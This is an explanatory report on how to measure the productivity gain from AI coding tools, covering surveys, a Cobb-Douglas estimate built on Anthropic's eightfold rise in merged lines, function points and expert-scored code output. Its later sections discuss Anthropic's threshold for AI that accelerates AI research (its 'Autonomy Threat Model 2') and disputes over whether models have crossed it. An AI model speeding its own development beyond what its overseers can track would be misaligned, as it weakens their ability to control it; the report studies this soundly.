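Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* look for softer signs than revenue, such as earlier completion and lower staff turnover. The interviewee who couldn't put a money value on a projected fifteen million lines of AI-written code a month suggested a "swimming-pool metric", which is whether employees have more time to enjoy life outside work. People who produce the same results in fewer hours are more productive, even if revenue hasn't changed.

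In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, while 37% said it had contributed to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Both figures cover all kinds of AI, not only coding tools. The flat 37% doesn't prove that the gains were flat, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would be counted the same way in both years. But large gains don't seem to have become more common, since the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant also stayed at about 6%.

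The results for software engineering are somewhat better. Among respondents whose organizations used AI for software engineering, about 31% said it had raised revenue and about a third said it had reduced costs. Software engineering ranked third for revenue gains, behind marketing and sales, and product development. These are respondents' own judgments, and many of their organizations may have no good way to check them. Respondents in the top 6% were twice as likely as others to say their organization had a defined process for measuring AI's impact.

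Finance executives also report larger productivity gains than their revenue estimates imply. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 of them in late 2025. At firms with 500 or more employees, executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 2.1% that year, but that it had raised revenue by only 1.0% and left employment almost unchanged, which implies a productivity gain about half as large. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects revenue that firms have yet to receive and quality improvements that sales figures don't capture. The executives may also have overestimated output, as the developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed. These multipliers of 1.01x to 1.02x cover whole companies, in which programmers may be a small part of the staff.

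### Startups whose revenue rose faster than their output

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment on 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The multiplier was larger for revenue than for tasks, whereas among GitHub developers it was smaller for releases than for lines of code.

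The typical startup probably did not come close to doubling its revenue, because the gains were largest among the top 10% of firms. The 1.9x revenue figure is also not a multiplier for AI coding, because the experiment tested information about how to use AI across a whole business, not access to coding tools, and the comparison group could use AI too. It does suggest that a firm's revenue can grow much faster than the number of tasks it completes when AI changes which tasks the firm chooses.

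### Why profit is hard to trace back to AI

Revenue and profit are closer to what a company wants than any count of code, and engineers can't raise them by splitting pull requests or writing longer functions. But even if AI makes engineers much more productive, competition can keep profit from rising. Suppose every maker of accounting software uses AI to build twice as many useful features. None gains an advantage, so none can charge more or win many new customers. Each has a revenue multiplier of about 1x, although its customers get better software for the same price.

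Economists saw this pattern in earlier spending on computers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity without Profit?*, concluded that productivity and value for consumers can rise while profits stay the same. They treated productivity, consumer value and profit as separate questions, so an assessment of a technology's value depends on which question a researcher asks. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* adds that competition makes profits and revenues a poor guide to a technology's value, and instead estimates consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay.

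Business results also change for many reasons unrelated to AI. Kohavi and colleagues show that this can distort even a comparison between successive weeks. In a controlled test on Microsoft's real estate site, a new version beat the old one by about 2% in clicks per page view in both weeks. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first week would have shown a gain of about 11%, because other things had changed. A company that compares its 2026 profit with its 2024 profit has to account for two years of such changes, including its own price changes and its competitors' new products.

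A company with many teams and users could get a better answer by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams, then using A/B tests to measure how much each team's features added to revenue. This would produce a value multiplier based on dollars rather than opinions. But a test that lasts a few weeks would miss a contract renewed a year later because of a new feature. It is also hard to value security work, repairs to old code or internal tools this way, since their benefits rarely show up as extra sales.

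## Estimating the value multiplier from a count of lines

A company that can't directly measure the value of its engineers' work could count something easier and use an economic model to convert the count into an estimate of value. Thomas Kwa of METR did this in July 2026 with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged lines of code per person, a figure that Anthropic expects to overstate the gain. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and no person other than Kwa has checked the mathematics, though Claude has.

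Kwa is estimating a value multiplier in Redwood Research's strict sense, which compares having AI with having every researcher do everything faster without it. As a commenter on a Redwood Research post pointed out, sped-up researchers without AI would still write less code than ordinary researchers with AI, and would do more of other things. Comparing the two cases therefore requires a rule for valuing a mix of code and other work.

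### The square root of eight

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, and combines them like this:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas function. When β is one half, the function is the square-root rule that METR used for documents and pull requests.

Set both quantities to 1 before AI, so that research output is also 1. With AI, code rises to 8. If AI doesn't help with anything else, other work stays at 1, because under this rule the best way to divide the day doesn't change when coding gets faster. Research output is then

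8^β × 1^(1 − β) = 8^β

and if β is one half, the multiplier is √8, or about 2.83x.

Kwa's assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is a guess. Kwa says one half is roughly the median of what people find reasonable, and uses it throughout despite being substantially uncertain about it. The result depends heavily on this share. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the multiplier falls below 2x if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding. It would be 1.68x at a quarter of the day, the share in the field study of 20 developers, and 1.34x at the 14% in Houck's earlier study. People who train AI models may well code more than the developers in those studies, but Kwa has no data on how Anthropic's researchers spent their time.

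The estimate is too low because it assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### Why the elasticity barely matters at 8x

The Cobb-Douglas rule fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. Kwa also tried other values of the elasticity, σ, using the same kind of function that Demirer and colleagues used for the stages of software production. Let *g* be how many times faster an hour of coding has become, *M* the multiplier in lines and *U* the value multiplier. If researchers always divide their time to get the most value, then

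U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For any assumed elasticity, Kwa can set M to 8, solve for g and then calculate U.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Value multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
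| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. Writing eight times as many lines in fewer hours would require an enormous speedup in coding. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly the whole day coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

A higher elasticity therefore has two opposite effects. It makes any given coding speedup more valuable, but it also means that the speedup behind the 8x was smaller. Kwa shows how nearly they cancel with an approximation for elasticities close to one:

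change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is e² (about 7.39). When M is 8, it is 0.08, so the value multiplier stays within about 3% of 2.83x for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.

The estimate is this stable only because lines happened to rise eightfold. If they had risen 17.3-fold, as in the GitHub study, the same formulas would give 3.3x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.3x at 2. A measurement of coding speed would also be much less informative than a count of lines. If we knew only that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the value multiplier could be 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 or 4.5x at 2. Kwa prefers line counts because they also reflect how people have changed their use of time.

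The 8x figure also limits how low the elasticity can be. If code and other work were perfect complements, every piece of code would need a matching amount of other work. Researchers who used to spend half the day on other work could at most double it by spending the whole day on it, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that coding has become less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of the time, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. Anthropic could narrow this down by measuring what share of their time its researchers now spend coding.

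### When AI speeds up minor code the most

Kwa's basic model treats all code alike, but AI probably helps most with the least important code. A second version therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, which can't easily replace each other. It assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code.

| Share of earlier coding time on low-stakes code | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Value multiplier |
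|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

In the 50% row, researchers write nearly 12 times as many low-stakes lines and about four times as many high-stakes ones, for an average of 8x. Because the smaller increase in high-stakes code limits the value of the rest, the code as a whole is worth only about 6.2 times as much as before. The square root of 6.2 is about 2.49.

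Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would require speedups even larger than 44.9x, and shares above 90% because researchers also had to review code and run large experiments. No measurement supports the assumed cube root. The result also depends somewhat on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one kind of code replaces the other. Varying it from 0.5 to 2 changes the multiplier by about 2% in the 50% row, but by 11% in the 90% row and 17% in the 30% row.

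### What a line is worth now

Both versions of the estimate assume that a line of code does as much as it did before 2025. The best evidence on verbosity is METR's sketchy estimate that developers used 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives about 4.4x, which lowers the result of the version with two kinds of code to between 1.84x and 2.08x. This correction alone brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2x, and he had set out to show that the multiplier was higher than that.

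The correction is very uncertain. Under the square-root rule, the two ends of METR's interval for verbosity give multipliers of 2.56x and 1.76x. One reader of Kwa's analysis guessed that AI uses 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps 50% to 100% more after counting poor tests and instruction files for agents. A reply put the factor anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. It proposed measuring verbosity by having an AI delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much each shrinks.

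Extra lines can also add functions that hardly help research. The model partly allows for this by assuming that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless. People at METR mostly get a speedup of less than 25x when writing it. Someone who spends an hour on a job that would take 25 hours by hand gives up an hour of other work, so the job should be worth at least 4% of 25 hours of ordinary coding. If half of the eightfold total were worth only that minimum, the total would be equivalent to about 4.2x in ordinary code, and the square-root rule would give 2.04x.

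That 4% minimum, like the rest of the model, assumes that people choose their work sensibly. They may instead write code because it is fun, because company policy encourages it, or because they misjudge how much it helps. A commenter added that code output is visible to everyone and makes headlines, which probably encourages more of it. The same commenter pointed out that Kwa's reasoning can be reversed. Kwa trusts researchers to use their time well and concludes that code must substitute fairly easily for other work. Someone equally sure that it doesn't would conclude from the same count of lines that researchers are writing too much code.

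Another commenter, who builds software with agents, described this kind of bottleneck. The commenter's team could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before, and the shortage of ideas now limited the team more than coding did.

The 8x also covers everyone who merges code at Anthropic, not only researchers. One commenter thought most of the new code went into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but do little for research. Suppose researchers and product engineers each wrote half the lines in 2024. If researchers now write four times as much and product engineers twelve times as much, the total rises eightfold, but the researchers' value multiplier is √4, or 2x. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gain were mostly in other jobs, but doubts that changes in who counts as a contributor explain much of the rise.

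Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, considers this a bigger problem than Kwa does. Rush's guesses about verbosity and low-value code leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and taking the square root gives a multiplier of about 1.6x. That is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's staff as a whole, though Redwood guessed about 1.75x for research engineering alone. Rush finds it plausible that an individual researcher is twice as productive, but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one number, since "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully."

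Errors of this kind could bring the multiplier below 2x without being very large. METR's central estimate for verbosity is enough to lower it to 2x, and even a small amount of nearly useless code would then push it lower. Kwa argues that a multiplier below 2x would require both very large errors and little help from AI outside coding. The second condition is the stronger part of this argument, because a 1.3x speedup in other work would raise the multiplier after the verbosity correction to about 2.4x under the square-root rule.

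### The same rule applied to GitHub

Demirer and colleagues counted both lines of code and releases for developers on GitHub, which allows a check of the square-root rule. Lines rose 17.3-fold, which implies a value multiplier of about 4.2x, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. This comparison is rough, and neither Kwa nor Demirer and colleagues made it. The gap is smaller when the most and least active developers are excluded. For interactive agents, lines then rose fivefold, which implies 2.2x, while releases rose 1.27-fold.

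Kwa also puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more, while Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25. But a lower elasticity alone doesn't make Kwa's multiplier much smaller. With an elasticity of 0.25 and an eightfold rise in lines, Kwa's formulas still give about 2.5x. That result requires coding to be about 270 times as fast and researchers to spend only 1.5% of their time on it. If they kept spending half their time coding, the same elasticity and rise in lines would give only 1.26x. The value of the extra code therefore depends mostly on whether researchers move their time to the work that now limits their output.

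Someone who merges eight times as much code is unlikely to spend only 1.5% of the week on it. If the elasticity at Anthropic were 0.25, the more likely explanation for the 8x increase would be that researchers write far more code than they can use, and the gain would be closer to 1.26x than to 2.5x.

The GitHub results can't show that this is happening, because they measure a different elasticity. Kwa's elasticity is between code and everything else a researcher does. The GitHub elasticity is between the output of one stage of software production, such as commits, and human effort at the next, such as review. Review time might be a poor substitute for commits even if quick experiments are a good substitute for long thought.

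The two cases also differ in the people measured and the final unit of output. The 17.3x figure is weighted heavily toward developers who had been doing very little, while Anthropic's 8x compares average output per person at one company. A release can contain more than it used to, so 1.3x may understate the gain in value on GitHub. Much research code is run once for an experiment and never becomes part of a release. Even so, the comparison gives reason to doubt that the square root of a line count is a safe general rule, especially when most of the extra lines come from people who used to write few.

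### From a researcher's output to research progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, measured in a different unit from Kwa's. A model can reach it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its rate. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't treat twice as much code per person as twice the rate of progress, and that it expects doubling the rate of progress to take far more than doubled productivity.

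In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that AI's help was "well short of" a sustained doubling and was mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment. Kwa quotes this wording but attributes it to the April card.

A multiplier of 2.83x for each researcher is compatible with Anthropic's estimate of less than 2x for progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Redwood Research:

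research progress = (researcher multiplier)^0.55 × (computing multiplier)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers, which would give 1.4x to 2.1x.

Redwood adds another step that Kwa leaves out. It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, which don't get larger when researchers work faster. Overall AI progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓).

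Estimates of the productivity multiplier researchers would need to double the pace of progress vary widely. Redwood understands that the figure is about 8x in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's April card implies about 40x, since it puts the requirement at roughly ten times the 4x that its staff reported.

| Estimate | Researcher multiplier needed for 2x progress |
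|---|---|
| Kwa, using Redwood's rule for research only | 3.5x |
| Redwood Research, including training runs | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | about 8x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x |

If Anthropic's figure followed a rule of the same form as Redwood's, the exponent would be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain for every researcher would speed up progress by only 1.3x. Anthropic has not published its calculation. Redwood suggests that the 40x might come from a survey whose answers don't correspond to any particular kind of speedup.

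Kwa worries that progress could become very fast before crossing such a threshold, because growth in computing power doesn't count toward it. Computing power is tripling each year, which by Redwood's rule speeds up research by about 1.6x a year. If computing power grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

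### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Measuring the pace of AI progress also requires a unit. Anthropic uses an index that combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model, and tracks how fast its best score rises. In April, Anthropic estimated that this score had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the turning point as before it, depending on where it placed that point.

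Anthropic did not count the jump as reaching the threshold, because it attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that the AI models of the time had given no significant help, but Anthropic kept the details secret. It had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that they were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

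Anthropic also argued that the jump could reflect only help from earlier models, not from the one it was assessing. Redwood Research thinks this gets the implication backward, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, stronger ones should speed it up even more.

Claude Mythos 5 set the next high on the index in June. It scored about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic took this as evidence against a continuing acceleration, which should have widened the gap.

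Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold to what SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates." This makes the baseline an earlier period. The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published the next month, described the company's own use of AI as a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI kept it level, the multiplier would be 2x compared with having no AI and 1x compared with the earlier period.

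The September card reported no sustained doubling due to AI. But it mentioned early signs of potential acceleration and warned that Anthropic's indicators lag, so they might not show a very recent change. METR, which had tested the model, suspected that the staff's 4x estimates from April were too high.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing first warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and an amendment on November 10 announced that it had. Anthropic based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

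One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was much less satisfied with the card and titled the section on the threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

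The November decision rests partly on a forecast, so it doesn't show that AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. It also can't confirm Kwa's estimate, which is about the output of individual researchers in the second quarter of 2026. If Redwood's rule is roughly right, those researchers could have been 2.83 times as productive while the company's pace of AI progress was still far from doubled.

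## Attempts to define a standard unit of output

Kwa needed an economic model to turn lines of code into value because a line has no fixed worth. A better unit would make much of that conversion unnecessary because each unit would be worth about the same. Two programs that do the same job would get the same count, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Engineers would find it hard to raise the count without doing more useful work, and a company could afford to measure it every month.

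Lines of code meet only the last of these needs. Revenue comes closer to meeting the first, but companies can rarely trace it to particular engineering work. *Defining Productivity* uses "construct validity" to mean how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, and warns that industry studies often assume construct validity without demonstrating it.

### Trimming the line count

The easiest proposal to carry out keeps lines of code as the unit but corrects for padding. In this test, proposed in the discussion of Kwa's estimate, an AI deletes needless lines from samples of human and AI code.

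Suppose 1,000 lines that people wrote in 2024 can be reduced to 800 necessary lines, and 1,000 lines that AI wrote in 2026 can be reduced to 500. An average AI line is then worth 0.625 of an average human line (500 ÷ 800). If AI wrote all of the 2026 code, an eightfold rise in total lines would be a fivefold rise in necessary lines.

Deciding what the code "does" is the hard part. A program runs the same after someone deletes all its tests, so the rules for deleting code have to protect tests or leave them out of both samples. An AI that checks its deletions only against existing tests may remove safeguards that no test covers. The samples also need to contain similar work, because single-use scripts may be more padded than payment code no matter who writes the code.

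Trimming can't detect code that nobody needed. A dashboard that no one opens may not have a single spare line.

### Function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 to measure a program by what it does for its user instead of by its length. In the version that later became standard, a counter lists the program's inputs, outputs, inquiries and stored files, along with any files it reads from other programs. Each item gets a weight that depends on its complexity. A small hotel's booking program might score as follows, with every item rated average:

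| Part of the program | Type | Number | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms to add, change and cancel a booking | Input | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Monthly report with calculated totals | Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Booking search | Inquiry | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Records of bookings and guests | Stored file | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Price list kept by another program | Outside file | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | | | 48 |

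Function points were meant to correct a distortion in counting lines of code, which made teams look less productive when they used better programming languages. Suppose one team writes the hotel program in assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual steps, and needs 10,000 lines and ten months. Another team uses a more modern language and needs 2,500 lines and five months. The second team wrote half as many lines per month (500 against 1,000) but delivered twice as many function points per month (9.6 against 4.8). AI tends to cause the opposite distortion, because wordy code makes a team look more productive than it is. Function points correct for that too, since the hotel program scores 48 whether it takes 2,500 lines or 5,000.

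Function points are less successful at making each unit worth the same. Albrecht settled the original weights by debate and trial, for the business systems of the 1970s. The cancellation form counts for four points even if no guest ever cancels, while a difficult pricing formula behind a form may add none. Repairs and speed improvements also score nothing because they don't add to what the program offers, so Claude's 800 error fixes at Anthropic would probably have scored zero.

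Most firms don't use function points, largely because a trained person has to classify every item to count them, whereas counting merged pull requests takes almost no effort. The result also depends on that person's judgment. Someone who rated every part of the hotel program as simple would use lower weights and get 35 points instead of 48. If a company changed the person counting between two quarters, it could report a multiplier of 1.37x for identical work. An AI could probably do much of the classifying today, which would reduce the effort but wouldn't make every point equally valuable.

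Story points, the scores many teams use to estimate the effort of a task, are meant for planning a team's next few weeks. Each team sets its own scale, so one team's 60 points may be less work than another's 30, and a single team's scale can drift over the years. *Defining Productivity* adds that rewarding completed points encourages people to inflate their estimates. AI can have the opposite effect, leading a team to give the same work fewer points, as happened with the team whose three-point tasks had become much bigger. Story point ratios between teams or years therefore mean little.

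### Code scored by experts

Another approach is to estimate how much work each code change represents. *The standard coder* (2019) trained a model to predict how long it would take to code a change, such as one that deletes two lines from a Java file and adds eight. It proposed comparing these estimates, in standard hours, with the hours developers actually worked. The estimates covered only coding, not planning.

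The main current attempt comes from a research group at Stanford University. In *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2024), ten Java experts with 11 to 24 years of experience independently rated 70 commits by 18 authors. For each commit, they estimated how many hours they would need to write the code, and how many to complete the change with debugging and testing. They also rated its difficulty, maintainability and structure, and the author's experience.

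The group then trained a model to predict the experts' average ratings from features of the code, such as its complexity, the classes and methods changed, and the number of lines added or deleted.

| What the experts judged | Reliability of their average | Model's correlation with their average |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
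| Difficulty | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The model was much better at judging how much work a change took than how maintainable it was. The experts' agreement was also weaker than it looks, because the reliability figures describe an average over ten people. The standard formula for converting them to a single rater gives

0.82 ÷ (10 − 9 × 0.82) ≈ 0.31

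for total hours, and about 0.10 for maintainability. One senior engineer's opinion of a commit is therefore a poor measure, and averaging over a panel is essential.

The 0.86 may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. According to the paper, the researchers held out one expert at a time rather than one commit, so the model could have learned from nine experts' ratings of the same commits on which they tested it. That is easier than scoring new code. The group has since expanded its training data. AI Engineer's *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025), an account of a talk by Yegor Denisov-Blanch, describes panels of 10 to 15 experts and millions of evaluations. Slides from another of his talks, *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (2025), put the correlation above 0.85 but don't explain how the group tested it.

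BlueOptima's *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* objects that the paper never compared the experts' estimates with recorded working time, so the experts could agree with one another and still be wrong. The objection is sound, although BlueOptima sells a competing measure. According to Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), Simon Obstbaum, a member of the Stanford group, has since said that the scores correlated well with time logs at companies that keep them. Obstbaum gave no figure for the correlation.

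Some of this error would not affect a multiplier. If the experts' hour estimates were all double the true figures, the ratio between two periods would stay the same. An error that differs between human and AI code would distort the ratio, and the 2024 paper doesn't report results separately for AI-written code. Because the number of lines is one of the model's inputs, wordier code might score as more work. Researchers could check this with the trimming test, scoring an AI-written change before and after deleting its needless lines. If the score dropped, the unit would still be counting verbosity as output.

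Keeping a formula for measuring output secret makes it harder for engineers to game, but also prevents outsiders from fully checking a multiplier calculated with it. BlueOptima keeps its core formula secret, citing the damage that gaming could do. The Stanford paper names the kinds of features its model uses but doesn't give the full formula, though the group offers university researchers access to the model.

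### What the Stanford model found about AI

The group's best-known case is a 350-person team that adopted AI in May 2025. Over the next four months, it merged 14% more pull requests than in the four months before, a multiplier of 1.14x. The model's measure of effective, expert-judged output rose only 1%, a multiplier of 1.01x. Rework (changes to recently written code) rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, and the code quality score fell by 9%.

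This was a before-and-after comparison of one team. The quality score measures maintainability, which the 2024 version of the model estimated poorly, so the 9% fall is less certain than the flat output. More rework might mean that a team is repairing bad AI code, or that it is trying several versions of a feature because each now takes little effort to build.

A broader comparison paired 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that didn't. The median gain was about 10% as of July 2025. The slides also give rough ranges based on data from early 2025, with gains of 30–35% for simple tasks in new projects and 5–10% for complex tasks in existing ones. A company's multiplier could therefore rise just because it started more new projects.

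Those figures predate most of today's agents. The group has since had to change its method, because there are almost no teams without AI left to compare against. Obstbaum's talk gave no new median but reported that the gap between stronger and weaker teams had grown to as much as 60%, compared with 19% in the slides for July 2025. Some of that growth may come from the change in method.

Obstbaum, who once hoped to show that the "10x engineer" was a myth, said that such engineers were absent from the earlier data but are now starting to appear among people who are good at directing agents. This 10x figure compares one engineer with another, so it doesn't measure how much AI multiplies productivity.

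The talk also revealed a weakness in a unit based on commits, which gives no credit for reviewing code or helping colleagues. Engineers' rankings had become much less stable since AI arrived, with many of the lowest-ranked moving to the top. One hypothesis is that these engineers used to spend their time on review and help, and now produce code themselves. The score would record that change as a pure gain even if the team lost review and help it needed.

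The group doesn't always use expert-judged output. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed open-source projects that had adopted agents and found 28–38% more commits. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% in those without saved instructions for the AI and by 27% in those with them. The researchers treat the idea that instructions explain this difference as a hypothesis, because better-organized teams may be more likely to write them. Counting commits lets the group build on earlier research, but the 28–38% can't be compared directly with the 10% from expert-judged output.

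### Hours for work that nobody would have done

Language models can also make the estimates in place of experts. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request in OpenAI's public Codex project. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on only two days out of 101.

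The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically but disagreed about the hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. This matters more for Epoch than for the Stanford group, because Epoch compares estimated hours with the real length of a day, so an error in scale doesn't cancel out. Language models may also be inconsistent. In a study summarized on Stanford University's *Participate in our Software Engineering Productivity Research*, four models gave varying assessments of the same commits when researchers repeated the same prompts.

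Even perfect time estimates would overstate the value of Cadillac tasks. An expert may be right that an app would take 300 hours to build by hand, but nobody would have spent that long on it. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built differently, so Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved.

METR's new-task multiplier is these hours divided by the hours worked. For the engineer whose pull requests became five times as fast, it was 3x, and the value multiplier was 2.24x. A model that scores only code would leave out that engineer's documents and give 5x.

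Rewording the question can fix part of this problem. Epoch asked about the exact change that was merged, so a needlessly elaborate design can raise the estimate. Asking how long a person would need to give users the same function in the simplest reasonable way would remove some of that excess. For work that only AI made worth doing, a more useful question is how many hours the company would have been willing to spend on it. For the 300-hour app, the answer might be five hours. However, an expert can't determine that number by reading the code, because it depends on how much the company values the work.

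### The case against a single unit

Some researchers think no single unit can work, however well anyone measures it, because software work has several results that matter and their relative worth depends on who is paying. A hospital may accept fewer features in exchange for fewer failures, while a startup with six months of money left may prefer the opposite. They value the same change differently, so no unit can be worth the same to both. *Defining Productivity* similarly calls the choice of definition a choice of values as much as a technical one.

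AI also has effects besides changes in output. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 developers at BNY Mellon and identified six factors in productivity with AI, including whether developers keep building technical expertise and feel that they own their work. A team could be losing expertise and that sense of ownership for a year before any count of its code changed.

The alternative is to report several measures together, as the SPACE framework recommends. One widely used set, from the DevOps Research and Assessment program, covers how often a team deploys new code, how long a change takes to be deployed, how often changes cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. These measures are harder to inflate than lines of code, but a team can do well on all four while building the wrong product. Teams can also measure waste, such as rework and waiting, which is often easier to observe than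 output.

Denisov-Blanch proposes a compromise in which a company would use expert-judged output as its main measure and try to raise it while keeping rework, code quality and staff well-being within healthy limits. Denisov-Blanch adds that even then, extra output creates value only if the company directs it at worthwhile products and engineering was the bottleneck.

Such a profile doesn't give a single overall multiplier. This hardly matters for the 350-person team, because nothing except the pull request count improved much. But if output had risen 30% while quality fell 9%, whether productivity improved overall would depend on how much the company cared about each. Two companies with mixed results can't be ranked without deciding how much weight each measure gets, and a forecaster who needs one number for a model of AI progress can't use a profile at all. A company can also advertise whichever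 measure rose most, unless it commits to a main one beforehand.

Asking managers about value, as METR recommends, produces a single number. Managers can take into account code reviews, documents and decisions not to build something, which commits don't record. But one manager's 2x may not mean the same as another's, and a manager who regularly checks a dashboard of merged pull requests may just repeat what it shows.

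The Stanford group has some evidence against relying on engineers' own ratings. It asked 43 engineers to rank their productivity against the global average, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with the model's ranking. This counts against the engineers' ratings only if the model is right, though, and engineers may know about useful work that it doesn't measure.

A company could use a sample of finished projects to test whether expert hours measure its output well. Managers from other teams would judge what each project was worth, without knowing how much AI had contributed, and experts would estimate how many hours it would have taken by hand. If worth per expert hour were about the same for projects with and without AI, hours would be a reasonable unit for that company. If it were much lower for the AI projects, the company would know roughly how much to reduce its multiplier.
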